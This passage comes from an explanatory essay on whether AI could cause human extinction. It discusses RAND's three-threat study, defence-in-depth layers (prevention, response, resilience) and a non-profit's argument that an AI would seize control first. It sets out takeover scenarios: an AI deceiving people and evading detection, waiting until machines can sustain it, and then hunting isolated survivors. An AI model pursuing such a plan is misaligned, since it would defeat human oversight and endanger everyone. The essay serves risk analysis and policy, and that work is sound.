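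| Threat | What might leave survivors | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would cut themselves off | The team couldn't say how likely extinction is, or rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Perhaps nothing, if the heating went far enough | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear what AI would contribute |

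Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The total is a little misleading, because if the deaths were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 people would have one survivor, who would first have to find other people. Communities that avoided infection would have much better prospects. This is why RAND concluded that an AI would have to take further action against isolated groups after the pandemic had killed most people.

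On climate, the team thought people could survive an acceleration of ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more powerful than carbon dioxide, and the report calls their deliberate use "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". So although Vermeer's summary is that AI would find it very hard to kill us all, his team didn't confirm the claim it set out to test, and couldn't have done so by examining only three threats.

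The report also considers that a capable attacker might use several methods together, in which case none of them would have to be so deadly alone. Even a population large enough to recover would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster and could die out later, so Q depends on how far ahead the analyst looks.

The team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
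- control over key physical systems, such as those for launching weapons or manufacturing chemicals
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research, all of which would help against other dangers too.

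The first item, intent, conflicts with Bostrom's scenario, in which the paperclip maximiser kills people though none of its goals concern them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins similarly describe an AI that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. Humans have wiped out other species without setting out to. RAND's team found that extinction needs intent in the three scenarios it examined, and the report limits the claim to those, so other routes to extinction may not need it.

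### Prevention, response and resilience

RAND's policy proposals work at different stages, since reducing nuclear arsenals makes a disaster less likely while pandemic surveillance helps people contain one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort such measures into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everybody or preventing a long-term recovery, either of which would end in extinction. The first two layers determine P(C) in the formula, and the third determines most of Q. The match isn't exact because the layers don't cover disempowerment and other existential outcomes that don't involve extinction.

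They also classify risks by how the risks get past each layer. At the prevention layer, harm caused by a small group is an unseen risk if the group didn't know of the danger, an accident if it foresaw the harm but didn't intend it, and a malicious risk if it intended the harm. In 2020 they gave advanced AI as a possible unseen risk. The companies that build it now discuss the danger openly, so an unintended AI catastrophe would more likely count as an accident. The distinction matters because looking ahead for unknown dangers helps against unseen risks, while fail-safe designs and lessons from earlier accidents help against known ones.

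As an invented example, suppose a threat has a 20% chance of getting past prevention, then a 50% chance of getting past response, and then a 1% chance of getting past resilience. The chance of extinction is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.01, or 0.1%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Defense in depth* points out that halving the chance of getting past any one layer halves the total. Cutting the 1% to 0.5% is therefore worth as much as cutting the 20% to 10%, so people should start with whichever is cheaper. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend substantial amounts on all three layers.

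*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes work on AI risk as concentrating almost entirely on prevention and alignment. If so, there may be cheap ways to improve resilience that nobody has tried. *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to it. Its examples include stocks of vaccines and antibiotics, and systems designed so that people can keep critical functions running when an AI fails.

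Resilience can also make response easier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses the harm people might do by restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI, and suggests national plans for supplying food and water while that infrastructure is off. A government that knew its citizens could manage for two weeks without a power grid would have less reason to hesitate to shut it down. The same supplies would help the survivors if the shutdown failed to contain the AI.

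### An adversary that keeps going

Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence might seek out the people who survived the initial catastrophe, and it could also destroy their food stores or stop them from rebuilding. People who expect AI to cause extinction often give this as a reason why humanity's record of surviving disasters offers little reassurance.

If a catastrophe leaves 50 isolated communities, and each independently has a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If there is also a 30% chance that an AI finds and destroys them all, the chance that nobody survives rises to about 30%. With P(C) at 10%, the risk of extinction through catastrophe goes from 0.05% to 3%. The risk rises this much because the communities' main protection was that they would fail independently, and the AI is a common cause of failure.

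This requires the AI to still be running. The RAND report argues that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI capable of planning all this would presumably know that and wait until machines could run the power stations and chip factories. An attack before then could kill most people but also destroy the AI.

The AI also needs a reason to pursue the survivors. A few thousand people on a cold island may have nothing useful to it, and reaching them would take resources. It might still treat them as a threat, since they could one day build a rival AI. If its goal required all the Earth's land and energy, it would eventually need the island too.

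Finally, the AI needs a way to reach the survivors, and there must be nobody left who can stop it. Other surviving AI systems might be able to stop it if their aims conflicted with its own or if they were still under human control.

If each of these three conditions has a two-in-three chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about 30%, the figure in the example. If each has a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three is 0.8%, and the chance that no community survives is only 1.3%. People who disagree about the adversary are therefore likely to disagree about specific questions, such as how soon an automated economy could maintain itself.

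The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, makes a different version of the reply in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would use only three methods. More importantly, it argues that an AI would take control first and could then kill people by any means and over any length of time. On this view, an AI would need to kill only a tiny fraction of humanity to gain power over the rest. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender.

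One commenter replied that this rests on too many unsupported assumptions and that the post should have given a concrete example of how an AI would do it. The commenter also thought the post had changed the question, because RAND had asked about extinction, not loss of control. Someone in the discussion answered that whoever controls a population can make some of its members kill the others, and that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to do so.

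Rotterdam shows that a population can surrender after relatively few deaths, but not that the loss of control would last. Allied armies drove the occupiers out of the Netherlands within five years. They could do this because Germany had never controlled the countries those armies came from. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside enemies, but to gain that control it would have to defeat or win over every government and every rival AI. Having billions of years would help it only after that.

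The order of events also changes what the argument has to establish. If people permanently lose control before the killing starts, humanity has already reached the third endpoint, which Carlsmith, in his last premise, gives a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe. Whether the AI later kills everyone matters enormously to the people alive then, but it makes little difference to the total existential risk. The Observatory can therefore leave open how an AI would reach the most remote settlements, but it still has to explain how the AI would gain permanent control, which is the subject of Carlsmith's fifth premise.
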